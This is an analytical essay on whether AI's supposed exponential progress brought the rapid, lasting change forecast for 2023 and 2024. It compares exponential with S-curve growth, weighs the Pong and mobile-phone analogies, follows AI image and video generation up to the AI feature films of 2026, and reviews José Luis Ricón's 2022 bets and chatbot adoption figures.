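# Whether exponential progress in AI brought the rapid, permanent change predicted for 2023 and 2024

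## The claim and the growth curves behind it

Between 2022 and 2024, many people who built, sold or wrote about artificial intelligence (AI) argued that the technology was still young and improving exponentially, and would therefore mature and permanently change society within a few years. Some compared it with Pong, the 1972 video game, and others with the first mobile phones, suggesting that AI would develop as video games and phones had, only faster.

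The argument spread as a series of new products introduced AI to the general public. In 2022 the company OpenAI let outsiders try DALL-E 2, which turns a typed description into a realistic picture within seconds. At the end of that year it released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model, which produces text by predicting likely next words. GPT-4, a much stronger model, followed in March 2023. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose (2022), in *We Need to Talk About How Good A.I. Is Getting*, quoted Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI risk at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra said that AI systems can go "from adorable and useless toys to very powerful products" surprisingly quickly.

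Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made the case more fully a year later in *Be Prepared for Another Year of Exponential Growth*. The essay appeared in *Hopes for 2024*, the 27 December 2023 issue of the newsletter The Batch, alongside short essays by five others in the field. Scott wrote that AI was in "a period of sustained exponential growth" and that generative AI, which produces text and images, was "still in its infancy". He argued that people see the curve only every couple of years, when a model such as GPT-4 comes out, and forget in between how fast it climbs. He asked readers to remember that "the next sample from the exponential is coming" and warned that those who failed to prepare would end up too far behind.

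Kevin Scott did not say what quantity was growing, how quickly it doubled or when AI would be mature. A New Year's letter doesn't need those details, but without them almost nothing in 2024 could have proved him wrong. Andrew Ng, who introduced the same issue, agreed that AI was progressing faster than ever, then listed things he expected to stay the same for a decade, including poverty, climate change and AI's need for good data.

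### The argument in steps

Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. AI is at an early stage, about where video games were with Pong.
2. AI is improving exponentially.
3. Earlier technologies at that stage went on to mature: they came to do their main job reliably for ordinary users, and further gains became small.
4. So AI will mature within a few years.
5. Society will then change quickly and for good.

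Any one of these can be false while the rest are true.

The YouTuber Tom Scott built a video around the question of whether AI is at an early stage. His newsletter of 13 February 2023, *A lot of good things! Also, I got scared*, announced it as a personal story titled "I tried using AI. It scared me". He had asked ChatGPT to help with an email problem, and the result unsettled him. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Thinking About ChatGPT and the Future* (2023) summarises his reasoning. Technologies tend to follow an S-curve, or sigmoid, which climbs slowly, then steeply, then levels off. If AI was near the top, little would change. If it was in the middle, people would get some great new tools. If it was at the beginning, ChatGPT was another Napster, the music-sharing service of 1999, and a huge number of professions were about to be upended.

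Tom Scott did not claim to know where AI was on the curve. One viewer, in the blog post *How much will AI change our world?* (2023), guessed that it was at the bottom and added that nobody could be sure until they looked back. Three years later, Birchtree's *Tom Scott on AI in February 2023* found that the video had held up well. By then, nobody would trust GPT-3.5, the model that had frightened Scott, to find typos. That progress seems enough to rule out the top of the curve, but it is much weaker evidence for whether AI was at the beginning or in the middle.

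The claim of exponential improvement can also fail, because fast early growth need not be exponential. In *Is it growing exponentially fast?* (2016), the epidemiologists Chowell and Viboud warned that modellers often take exponential growth for granted, and simulated what happens to forecasts when that assumption is wrong.

People also argue from earlier technologies. They pick Pong because they know what came after it, and nobody compares AI with a gadget that never developed further. Aircraft stopped getting faster even as aviation matured. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 blog essay from Astral Codex Ten, describes how the speed record rose as propellers gave way to jets and jets to ramjets, then stuck at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had the economic or political will to develop anything better.

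Even if all of that turns out in AI's favor, "within a few years" does not follow, because exponential growth can be fast or slow. Suppose a technology has to become a hundred times better before it is mature. That takes just under four years if its performance doubles every seven months, but more than thirteen if it doubles every two years.

### Capability, adoption and social effect

The last step, from a mature technology to a changed society, has several stages. Capability is what an AI system can do when tested. Adoption is how many people or organisations use it, and how much. Social effect is what happens to jobs, output, schools or politics as a result. Researchers measure capability with test scores, adoption with surveys and user counts, and social effect with economic statistics. The three can change at very different speeds.

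Roose's column includes facts about capability and adoption, and a forecast of social effects. DALL-E 2's pictures were four times as detailed as those of the previous year's version, and more than a million people had signed up for Copilot, a tool that completes programmers' code. Cotra was forecasting "transformational AI", meaning AI good enough to bring large-scale economic and social change, such as the end of most white-collar jobs. Roose distinguished between these levels, cautioning that even fast improvements often take a while to reach the products people use.

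Cotra was impressed by the pace of AI capability and warned that toys become products quickly, but she still thought it more likely than not that the big social effect was over thirteen years away or would never come. She had just raised her probability of transformational AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, citing the rapid improvement of systems like GPT-3.

The shape of the curve also differs from level to level. Adoption, measured as a share of the population, must eventually flatten because it cannot pass 100%. A score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, has the same limit, so a flattening score may only mean that the test has become too easy. Capability in general has no known limit of this kind.

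### What "rapid" and "permanent" could mean

Whether change counts as "rapid" depends on what is measured and what it is compared with. For capability, it could mean a doubling time of under a year. For adoption, it could mean that weekly use rises from a tenth of adults to half within three years, and for social effect, that employment in a named occupation falls by a fifth within five. The choice between comparing AI with past technologies and comparing it with the forecast also matters, because AI could spread faster than any earlier technology and still fall short of a forecast for 2024.

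"Permanent" is harder to judge, because no one can observe permanence after two years. But one can observe whether a change survives the things that would normally undo it, such as fading novelty, higher prices or a provider shutting down. A change can outlast the product that caused it, as the change in how people get music outlasted the company Napster.

A permanent change can also be a change in either *level* or *growth rate*, a distinction that economists worry about a lot and popular forecasts mostly skip. A change in level moves a quantity up once and leaves it there, while a change in growth rate widens the gap every year. Suppose an economy normally grows by 2% a year and AI lifts that to 3%. If growth falls back to 2% after ten years, output stays about 10% above its old path. If growth stays at 3%, output is 34% above the old path after thirty years, and the gap keeps widening.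 The two cases are identical for the first ten years, so nobody could tell them apart from the output figures during that decade.

### Exponential and logistic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same factor in every equal period:

y(t) = y₀ · e^(kt)

Here y₀ is the starting value, k is the growth rate and e is about 2.718. The doubling time, 0.693/k, stays the same however large the quantity gets.

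The standard example in AI comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI system's time horizon as the length of task it completes with a given reliability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR uses over a hundred software tasks to estimate this horizon. In its original study, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown roughly 10% a month.

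The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write its rule of growth as:

rate of growth = k · y · (1 − y/L)

L is the ceiling. While y is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is practically exponential. As y approaches L the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth dies away. The curve that obeys this rule is:

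y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the midpoint, the moment at which y reaches half the ceiling.

The percentage by which the logistic curve falls below its early exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At 1% of the ceiling it is 1% below the exponential, at 10% it is 10% below, and at the midpoint it is 50% below. If u = e^(k(t − t₀)), the early exponential is L·u and the logistic curve is L·u/(1 + u), so the ratio of the logistic curve to the exponential is 1/(1 + u). The shortfall as a fraction of the exponential is therefore 1 − 1/(1 + u) = u/(1 + u), which is also y/L, the share of the ceiling reached.

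With METR's seven-month doubling time, the numbers look like this:

| Share of ceiling reached (= shortfall) | What the exponential predicts, as a share of the ceiling | How late the curve is running | Distance from the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01% | 3 days | 46 months before |
| 10% | 11.1% | 1 month | 22 months before |
| 25% | 33.3% | 3 months | 11 months before |
| 50% | 100% | 7 months | at the midpoint |
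| 90% | 900% | 23 months | 22 months after |

In the 10% row, if the exponential predicts a time horizon of five hours, the S-curve gives four and a half. That gap amounts to a delay of about a month, which could easily go unnoticed because new models come out at irregular intervals and the measurements are noisy. Less than two years later, the S-curve reaches its midpoint, where percentage growth is half what it was. A few years after that, the exponential forecast is too high by a factor of ten.

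### Why early data cannot show the ceiling

This exact equality is specific to the logistic curve, and early data can be even less informative for other S-curves. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of curves that are purely exponential up to half the ceiling and then slow down. Even unlimited perfect measurements from the early phase would reveal nothing about where growth stops. Technology adoption could plausibly follow such a curve. The first users are enthusiasts, and if later users decide differently, data on the enthusiasts carries no information about them.

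If we knew the curve was logistic, three perfect measurements would in principle be enough to determine it. Kevin Scott's "samples" are far from perfect, and they arrive every couple of years, so collecting three takes about four years. Sandberg and colleagues ran a simulation in which they estimated the ceiling of a logistic curve 500 times, each time from five slightly noisy points before its midpoint. With the growth rate unknown, the estimates were on average 12% too low. A forecaster makes only one estimate, which could be further off than the average, and the simulation had already excluded ceilings more than twice the true height.

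Fitted S-curves tend to underestimate future growth. The survey *Forecasting* (2020), which describes a study of 35,000 S-curves fitted to simulated data, warns that a fitted curve will flatten "as early and as low" as the procedure allows. It recommends choosing the fit with the highest ceiling. Forecasters of "peak oil" kept announcing an imminent decline in world production while production kept rising.

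A visible slowdown does not show that growth will soon end, either. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted an epidemic model to Spain's COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020, when the curve was already bending. The model gave only a 26% chance that the existing lockdown would bring a peak. The peak came around 18 April, perhaps partly because Spain tightened the lockdown on 30 March. In their model, a bend can lead to a peak or just to slower exponential growth, and it was hard to tell which even with error-free artificial data.

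In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models and found that its midpoint had already passed, on 6 June 2025. The S-curve's average squared error was about a twelfth of that of METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself, so the few recent models with long horizons dominate their fit. METR worked with logarithms, which give early and late models similar weight. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the comparison unfair, and they present plateauing as a plausible alternative to exponential growth rather than a refutation of it.

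The next model to come out landed above their curve, Astral Codex Ten reports. This is not very surprising, since the fitting bias would be expected to put the midpoint close to the present day, and it doesn't show that the exponential will last. For people who feel they know nothing about the causes of a trend, Astral Codex Ten suggests assuming that it will continue for about as long as it already has. Counting from 2019, that means seven more years, with a 22% chance of ending within two (2 / (7 + 2)). The rule is crude and depends on an arbitrary starting date, and Sandberg and colleagues urge caution with a similar rule.

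More useful, to my mind the best part of the Ge paper, would be an account of what is driving the growth.

Ge and colleagues treat AI capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for "reasoning", the newer practice of training models to work through a problem in steps before answering. As one curve levels off, the other takes over, so their product can look exponential for years. They estimate that the first curve's midpoint falls in November 2024 and the second's in June 2026. In their model, exponential progress lasts as long as new methods keep arriving, just as the airspeed record kept rising while new engines were being developed.

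### The "steep part" of the curve

Enthusiasts often said that AI had reached the steep part of its exponential. The YouTube video *4 Reasons AI in 2024 is On An Exponential* opens with this claim. An exponential has no such part, because over any fixed time s its value is multiplied by the same number, e^(ks), where k is the growth rate. Each stretch of the curve is therefore an enlarged copy of the stretch before. Where the curve seems to bend depends on the years plotted. If the years 2019 to 2023 fill the page, the curve seems to shoot up around 2022. If 2019 to 2026 fill a page of the same size, 2022 lies in the flat part and the curve seems to take off around 2025. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis is a multiplication, the same data form a straight line.

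When exponential growth seems to turn steep, the cause is usually a threshold outside the curve. *Microbial Primer*, an introduction to the growth of epidemics, gives the example of an Olympic swimming pool that starts with one drop of water, with the number of drops doubling every ten seconds. After five minutes the pool is about 1.5% full, and a minute later it overflows. The doubling time never changes, and the last minute seems dramatic because the pool has a fixed capacity. For AI, the equivalent threshold might be the point at which a system becomes reliable enough to do a whole job unsupervised. Claims about the steep part of the curve would be more useful if they named that threshold.

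An S-curve, unlike an exponential, has a steepest point on an ordinary scale. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) identifies this as the inflection point, after which growth slows. Anyone who means the phrase literally is therefore describing a technology whose growth is about to slow, which is presumably the opposite of what they intend. On a logarithmic scale, however, a logistic curve is steepest at the start and flattens from there.

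The choice of unit matters in the same way. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, took the logarithm of METR's time horizons so that steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line, and looked for departures from it. It found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. Those three measures lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

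## From Pong to lifelike games, and from blurred faces to AI video

The best-documented argument from Pong is Elon Musk's, which concerned simulated worlds rather than AI. At the Code Conference in California on 1 June 2016, Musk put the chance that humanity lives in "base reality", outside any computer simulation, at one in billions. The Washington Times (2016) reported the remark the next day, and Gizmodo's *Elon Musk: We're Probably Living in a Video Game* printed it at length. Musk said that games had been two rectangles and a dot forty years earlier, and that millions of people now played together in photorealistic 3D worlds. He argued that "if you assume any rate of improvement at all", games would become indistinguishable from reality. Billions of machines would then run them, so simulated worlds would vastly outnumber the real one.

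"Any rate of improvement at all" is a much weaker assumption than exponential growth, and it isn't quite enough to guarantee that games will match reality. Suppose games closed 40% of the original gap to reality in one decade, 20% in the next, 10% in the one after, and so on. They would improve forever but never close more than 80% of it.

Musk also allowed 10,000 years, so his argument left room for progress to slow a thousandfold. Anyone who says that AI is at the Pong stage and will mature within a few years is using Musk's starting point without his timescale. In his own example, getting from Pong to the games of 2016 took 44 years. At the same conference, he did give a date for another prediction, that people would be on Mars by 2025, and it was wrong.

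The version that compares AI itself with Pong has no known author, so it has no date or measure of success, but the history of game graphics can supply both.

### How games came to look real

Pong is a debatable starting point. Unity's *Where might AI take gamedev next*, a blog post from the maker of a popular game engine, begins in 1952 with OXO, a tic-tac-toe game on a computer the size of a room. Twenty years later, Atari's engineers built Pong from simple logic chips, with no processor or program, and the design was basic enough to sell for home use.

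Battlezone (1980) drew its 3D tanks as glowing outlines. Doom (1993) covered its walls with pictures of brick and metal but couldn't put one room above another. Full 3D worlds reached a mass audience in 1996, 24 years after Pong, with Quake and Super Mario 64. From 2001, graphics chips could run a small program for every pixel, so developers could calculate how light falls on skin or water instead of painting it on. By 2007, the jungle in Crysis could pass for a photograph at a glance, though characters still looked artificial when they talked.

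Cheaper transistors drove most of this. Drawing is also a job that splits up well, because a chip can work out thousands of pixels at once without any of them waiting for the others. The memory in home consoles, counting main and graphics memory together, gives a feel for the scale:

| Console | Year | Memory | Growth over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari 2600 | 1977 | 128 bytes | |
| PlayStation | 1994 | 3 MB | about 25,000 times |
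| PlayStation 2 | 2000 | 36 MB | 12 times |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 512 MB | 14 times |
| PlayStation 4 | 2013 | 8 GB | 16 times |
| PlayStation 5 | 2020 | 16 GB | 2 times |

Memory grew by a factor of 134 million from the first row to the last, doubling every 19 months on average. The PlayStation 5 breaks the pattern, probably in part because memory prices were no longer falling as fast as before.

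By then extra detail was also becoming invisible. Games build objects out of triangles, and for decades, adding triangles made heads rounder and rocks craggier. In May 2020 Epic Games demonstrated its Unreal Engine 5 on a PlayStation 5. The scenes contained over a billion triangles, of which the engine drew about 20 million in each frame, for a picture of roughly 3.7 million pixels. That is about five triangles per pixel, so adding more would make no visible difference.

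Much of the extra computing power now goes into simulating light. Ray tracing, which consumer graphics cards have supported in hardware since 2018, follows the paths of light rays through a scene. It takes a lot of computation, and many players struggle to see the difference. In an October 2025 exchange on the forum Hacker News, one user dismissed it as a lot of effort for slightly better reflections and shadows. LarsDu88, whose comment had started the exchange, argued that every generation thinks its graphics are unbeatable, and that AI models inside the game engine would finally make faces convincing. These are two anonymous opinions, but they are more compatible than the users seemed to think, because an old method can be near its limit while a new one starts out worse and later surpasses it.

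### From grey faces to films with sound

In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other. One produces pictures and the other learns to tell them from real photographs, so every gain by the second forces the first to improve. The World Economic Forum's *How has AI developed over the years and what's next?* shows nine AI-generated faces in order of year. The 2014 face is blurry, pixelated and in black and white. By 2017 the faces are hard to distinguish from photographs.

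Portraits are an easy case, though, since every face has the same parts in the same places. Drawing whatever a user types is much harder. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion managed it in 2022 with diffusion models, which work like this:

1. Developers take captioned pictures and add random noise to them, up to the point where only noise is left.
2. They train a network to predict, from a noisy picture and its caption, which part is the noise.
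3. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, with the user's words in place of the caption.

This procedure has no step that counts fingers. Hands are small in most photographs, and fingers bend and overlap, so a hand with six fingers can fit the learned patterns about as well as a hand with five. In November 2022 José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, suspected that image models work mainly with textures and represent objects poorly. He asked DALL-E 2 for a table with a monitor in the middle, a round green speaker on the right, and a laptop and an espresso machine on the left. None of the pictures contained an espresso machine, and three had no monitor. Midjourney's fourth version, which came out as he was writing, did better but still got the scene wrong. The fifth version, released in March 2023, drew far better hands.

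Video was a few years behind. Also in March 2023, a Reddit user posted about twenty seconds of AI-generated video of the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti, stitched together from two-second clips. Smith's face keeps changing shape and the noodles merge with his hands. The scene became the standard joke test for AI video. In February 2024 OpenAI showed Sora, which produced clips of up to a minute in which people walked down a street and stayed recognisable as the same people. Google's Veo 3 added speech and sound effects in May 2025.

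By November 2026, buyers expected AI video to include sound, and standard clips ran for 15 to 30 seconds, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026). The Chinese company Sand.ai released MAGI-2, one of the best systems, on 24 November. It makes up to 30 seconds of high-definition video in one pass, with dialogue, effects and music, as Faisal (2026) describes in *Sand.ai's MAGI-2 Makes 30 Seconds of 1080p Video With Sound*.

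Clip length has hardly improved since 2022, so measuring progress by length would miss most of it. Google's Phenaki already had demonstration videos of more than two minutes in 2022, while Sora's limit was one minute and MAGI-2's is 30 seconds. The quality of the footage has improved. In 2022, Ricón still saw a bear's eyes and a ship's sails appear and disappear within clips.

The usual measure of quality also has a weakness, because it only compares AI models with one another. A model could come first with clips that nobody would mistake for real footage. The testing firm Artificial Analysis shows people two clips without saying which model made which, asks which is better, and turns the votes into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Across four kinds of task, MAGI-2 averaged 1150, against 998.5 for the preview version that Sand.ai had released in August. With a gap that size, people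 would choose the newer model about 70% of the time. That's a large gain for three months, although the newer model is also about four times as big.

### Whether people can tell

By 2022, people could no longer tell AI-generated portraits from real ones. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (2022), Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid showed 315 people 128 faces each, drawn from 400 real and 400 generated ones. The participants were right 48.2% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Another 219 people, who first learned what flaws to look for and got feedback after every answer, were right only 59% of the time. A third group rated the generated faces as slightly more trustworthy than the real ones.

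In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025), Thomas Roca and colleagues at Microsoft used a wider range of pictures. Over 12,500 people played an online quiz that mixed photographs with generated images, and they got 62% of about 287,000 answers right. They did best on pictures of people and worst on landscapes, presumably because people know what faces look like better than they know what a particular landscape should look like. The players were looking for fakes, so people scrolling through a news feed probably do worse.

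*As Good As A Coin Toss* (Cooke et al., 2024) tested how well 1,276 people could tell AI-generated images, sound recordings and video clips from real ones. Overall accuracy was about 51%. The test material predates the public release of Sora.

All three studies used single images or short recordings, so they provide little evidence about longer pieces. A viewer who finds no fault in any single shot may still notice that a character's coat changes colour between shots.

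### The faults that remain

DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a November 2026 comparison of four leading Chinese models, opens with complaints from people who make AI video for a living. A character's face changes from one shot to the next. Chinese shop signs turn into gibberish that looks almost familiar. When someone lifts noodles with chopsticks, the noodles twist in a way that looks fake at once, more than three years after the Will Smith spaghetti video. The reviewers also warn that blows in fight scenes tend to land without force. Retries cost money, and a few test clips used up 100 yuan, or about $15.

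Someone making short clips can discard the failed ones, but a film-maker also has to make the good ones consistent with each other. In 2022, Ricón calculated that for a 90% chance that all of the more than 172,000 frames in a two-hour film are good, each frame would need to be right with a probability above 0.999999. He acknowledged that the calculation treats frames as independent, which they aren't, and ignores people's ability to try again.

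The numbers are much more manageable with 30-second clips. A two-hour film needs 240 of them, so if half of all attempts fail, the maker has to generate about 480. Computing time is not much of an obstacle either. *Can OpenAI's Sora Generate Pixar's Toy Story* (2024) estimated that one run of the whole film would take 424 hours on Nvidia's A100 hardware but under ten on the newer B100, though every change would require another run. Retries help much less with consistency, because clip 190 has to show the same face, coat and room as clip 12.

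Several teams tried to make whole films with AI in the autumn of 2026. *Odysseus: The Fall* runs for two and a half hours. Ash Koosha, cofounder of the company behind it, wrote, directed and scored the film and gave the hero his face. Critics panned it, according to gen-ai.news' *The 2.5-hour AI-generated Odyssey movie is 2.5 hours too long* (2026). *Sanxingdui*, the first fully AI-produced feature with a Chinese cinema permit, opened on 23 October. *Chinese and Elon Musk-linked AI films stumble at box office* (Chen, 2026) reported that it took about $213,000 in its first week on a budget of tens of millions of yuan, and that the share of seats filled fell to 0.2%. The experts in the article blamed the story rather than the visuals, while one cinemagoer complained of both a heavy "AI flavor" and a scattered plot.

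*Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a science fiction film by Zack London, opened in Los Angeles on 4 December to mixed early reactions, according to Camp's *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered* (2026). CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026) reported that AI generated every image in it. *First major film made with AI imagery opens in cinemas* (bdnews24.com, 2026) reported that the voices and music are human and that about 31 people worked on the film, by London's account in 60-hour weeks for a year. Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026) describes a series of vignettes set on a dying Earth, including a fight to the death between a man and a mollusk. Separate episodes suit a technology that has trouble keeping a character's face the same.

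### Ricón's predictions for 2026

Unlike most sceptics in 2022, Ricón wrote down what would prove him wrong. In an essay weeks before ChatGPT came out, he listed four things he thought AI would not do by 2026 and offered to bet up to $5,000 on each at even odds. He put his chance of losing any one bet at under 5%. He also said what he expected to improve.

| Ricón's prediction in November 2022 | Outcome by December 2026 |
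|---|---|
| No Hollywood-level feature film made from a prompt | Right so far |
| No complex program written end to end from a description | Conceded: he withdrew the bet in March 2025 |
| Language models won't write 30% or more of the interesting posts and news people read | Probably right, but hard to measure |
| No serious engineering project designed mostly by AI before 2026 | Probably right, with a disputed case |
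| Well-ordered text in images will be a solved problem | Largely right for still images; signs in video still go wrong |
| Textures will get better "for sure" | Right |
| Coherence across space and time will improve "a bit" | Much too cautious |

For the film bet, Ricón required at least an hour of film, a release in cinemas or on a large video site, and decent ratings, such as a Metacritic score above 60 from ten or more reviews. He allowed light editing but no manual steps in between. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* fails the last condition however critics rate it, because a crew spent a year on it.

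So Ricón is winning the bet, but on a narrower point than his essay suggests. He was doubtful mainly because he thought models without a real understanding of objects could not keep pictures coherent for long enough. People have now made feature films with AI tools, without filming anything, and released them in cinemas. I suspect that if he had heard about those films in 2022, but not the size of the crew, he would have thought he was at risk of losing. A prediction market at the time gave Hollywood-level AI films by 2026 a 32% chance, which he considered very high.

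He withdrew the software bet because he had come to think that a tool such as Claude Code, which writes and runs programs on request, could do the job, then or soon, from a long enough prompt. He had claimed a 5% risk on each of the four bets. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one failure was about 19%, so conceding one is not a bad result. The failure is still informative, because Ricón was most wrong about code, which a computer can run and check, and closest to right about films, where the only test is whether people like them.

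His third bet covers posts and articles that "the average reader" of his blog would want to return to or share, so honest judges could easily disagree. The fourth seems safe for cars, dams and computer chips. However, he also counted simpler devices, even a flashlight, and in June 2024 the Dubai company LEAP 71 test-fired a rocket engine that its software had designed. That software consists largely of rules that engineers wrote, so whether the engine counts as designed by hand is a subjective judgment.

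Ricón's prediction about method may turn out better than the bets. He thought the first real film from a prompt would come from a hybrid system that uses 3D models and software tools, as an animation studio does, rather than from one model that generates every pixel. *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (深眸财经, 2026), a Chinese essay on the AI video business, describes a move in that direction. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra can operate Blender, a 3D design program, and Unreal Engine. One user gave it a single open-ended instruction and got back a finished YouTube video with a script, a cloned voice, an AI presenter and music. A YouTube video is far from a feature film, but fixing a shot by changing a line of code is much more dependable than generating it again.

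### How far the comparison holds

Games took 24 years to get from Pong to full 3D and about 48 to reach more detail than a screen can show. AI took three years to get from grey smudges to convincing portraits, eight to produce convincing pictures of almost any subject, and eleven or twelve to produce high-definition video with sound. Judging by looks alone, AI went through the same stages about four times as fast as games, so people who expected it to be faster were right.

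This is partly because AI developers increased their computing power faster. According to the World Economic Forum article, the computation used to train the largest AI systems has doubled about every six months since 2010 and grew more than five-million-fold in ten years. At the rate console memory grew, that increase would have taken 35 years. AI developers also had a head start that Atari lacked, because they could use graphics chips that gamers had spent decades paying for and train their models on pictures that other people had already taken and captioned. These advantages make Pong a poor guide to AI's early pace, but they give no reason to expect that pace to continue.

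Games and AI video models also do different jobs. A game has to draw each frame within about a sixtieth of a second and respond to whatever the player does. A video model can take longer, and the viewer can't move around inside the result. Systems like Genie 3, which Google DeepMind showed in August 2025, are closer to games because they generate a world as the user moves through it, but Genie 3's worlds stayed consistent for only a few minutes. Ken Kutaragi, who created the PlayStation, suggested in October 2026 that the games industry had not caught up with AI (Đorđe P, 2026, *PlayStation creator Ken Kutaragi suggests the video game industry hasn't caught up*).

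The comparison fails most clearly on maturity, because games served their main purpose, entertainment, long before they looked real. In *A new era of computer gaming?*, the columnist Bruce Simpson (2026) recalls spending more than eight hours at a stretch on Adventure, a 1970s game made entirely of text. Players accepted Pong's rectangles because the game worked every time they put a coin in.

AI video developed in the opposite order, looking real before it was dependable. It already does some jobs well, such as making a striking ten-second clip when a few failed attempts don't matter. For longer work, it still has much room to improve and users have to check every shot, so it isn't mature in the usual sense. Realism hasn't guaranteed a lasting product either. OpenAI shut Sora down about two years after its first demonstration stunned people, and by November 2026 the company appeared to be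 preparing to bring it back.

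## How long mobile phones took, compared with chatbots

Unlike the Pong comparison, the phone comparison has a known author and a timescale. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made it by video at the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024. According to Combs, in *AI poised to change world 'like mobile phones did', says OpenAI's Sam Altman*, he likened current AI to the first cellphone, with a black-and-white screen that could only show numbers. He said it had taken "many decades" to get from there to the iPhone, so people should be patient. He expected AI to be much better in "a few more years" and "pretty remarkable" in a decade. Business Insider's *Sam Altman compares today's ChatGPT to a 'barely useful cellphone'* (2024) also reports that he admitted OpenAI had not yet seen as many world-changing uses as it would like.

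Altman's decade ends in 2034, so people who use the phone comparison to argue that AI will mature within a few years are predicting faster progress than he did. Even his decade is less than half the time phones took. The first handheld cellphone went on sale in 1983 and the iPhone in 2007.

The near-term half of his forecast has already come true. When he spoke, OpenAI's best public model, GPT-4 Turbo, mostly answered questions. By September 2026, the company was offering agents that take on ongoing responsibilities, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). If the length of software task that AI can complete, as measured by METR's time horizon, has kept doubling every seven months, it has grown nearly thirtyfold since his forecast.

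"Pretty remarkable" is too vague to test, but Altman also described a world in which everyone has a great personal tutor and personalised medical advice, which people can check in 2034. Neither use is close to reaching everyone yet. By mid-2025 about one ChatGPT message in ten involved tutoring, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, and in February 2026 at most a quarter of American adults used chatbots for medical advice.

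### Devices, networks and users

On 3 April 1973 in New York, Martin Cooper, a Motorola engineer, used a prototype mobile phone to call the head of research at Bell Labs, a rival. The phone weighed over a kilo and its battery lasted 20 minutes. The Christian Science Monitor's *The cellphone revolution kicked off 40 years ago today* (2013) recounts the call and what followed. Motorola took ten years to turn the prototype into a product, the DynaTAC 8000X, which it launched in 1983 at $3,995. The Boca Raton Observer puts that at close to $12,500 in today's money and dates the launch to 1984.

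Cooper blamed the wait mainly on manufacturing. In Inventors Digest's *Marty Cooper recalls his first portable cellphone call*, he explains that the filters that let both people talk at once had been as big as the phone, and his team had wired hundreds of components by hand.

A handset is also useless without a network. When Cooper made his call, AT&T was still asking American regulators for permission to develop a network, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024). The Nordic network that opened in 1981 served phones mounted in car boots. Operators then had to put up masts area by area, and they replaced much of the equipment with each new generation.

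| Year | Device | Network | Subscriptions per 100 people worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Prototype with 20 minutes of talk | No public cellular network | 0 |
| 1983 | First handset on sale, at $3,995 | First commercial network in the US | Close to 0 |
| 1991 | Phones that fit in a coat pocket | First digital GSM network, in Finland | 0.3 |
| 2000 | Cheap phones with text messaging | Digital networks in most countries | 12 |
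| 2007 | iPhone, from $499 | 3G in richer countries, though the first iPhone couldn't use it | 50 |
| 2016 | Smartphone sales peak at nearly 1.5 billion a year | 4G widespread in richer countries | About 100 |
| 2025 | | Mobile broadband within reach of over 96% of people | 112 |

Mobile handsets, networks and user numbers progressed at different speeds. Engineers had a working handset 27 years before even one person in eight had a subscription. Someone judging by the hardware in 1983 would have known that mobile phones worked but greatly underestimated how long it would take for everyone to have one.

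When mobile phones matured depends on what they were used for. For making calls, they were mature in richer countries by about 2000, some 17 years after they went on sale. The iPhone was a pocket computer that could also make calls, though hardly any better than earlier phones. It became much more useful in 2008, when Apple opened its App Store to other companies' software. Smartphones matured around 2016, when annual sales stopped growing, 33 years after the DynaTAC went on sale.

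Mobile phone subscriptions have now levelled off too. *The number of mobile broadband subscriptions is approaching the level of mobile-cellular subscriptions* (2024), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, put them at 112 per 100 people, after five years of growth at only 1.1% a year. ITU's *5G subscriptions already represent more than one-third of all mobile broadband subscriptions* (2025) gave the same figure.

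Many people have more than one subscription, so a figure above 100 doesn't mean that everyone has a phone. ITU's *Over four in five people worldwide own a mobile phone* (2025) found that Africa has 92 subscriptions per 100 people, but only 66% of its population own a mobile phone. American smartphone ownership has also flattened. It rose from 35% of adults in 2011 to 77% in 2016, then took until 2023 to reach 90%.

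### How fast chatbots spread

ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November 2022. It had a million users in five days and 100 million weekly users after a year, according to 문 (2026), in *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*. By October 2025 it had 800 million weekly users, so the number had doubled about every eight months for nearly two years.

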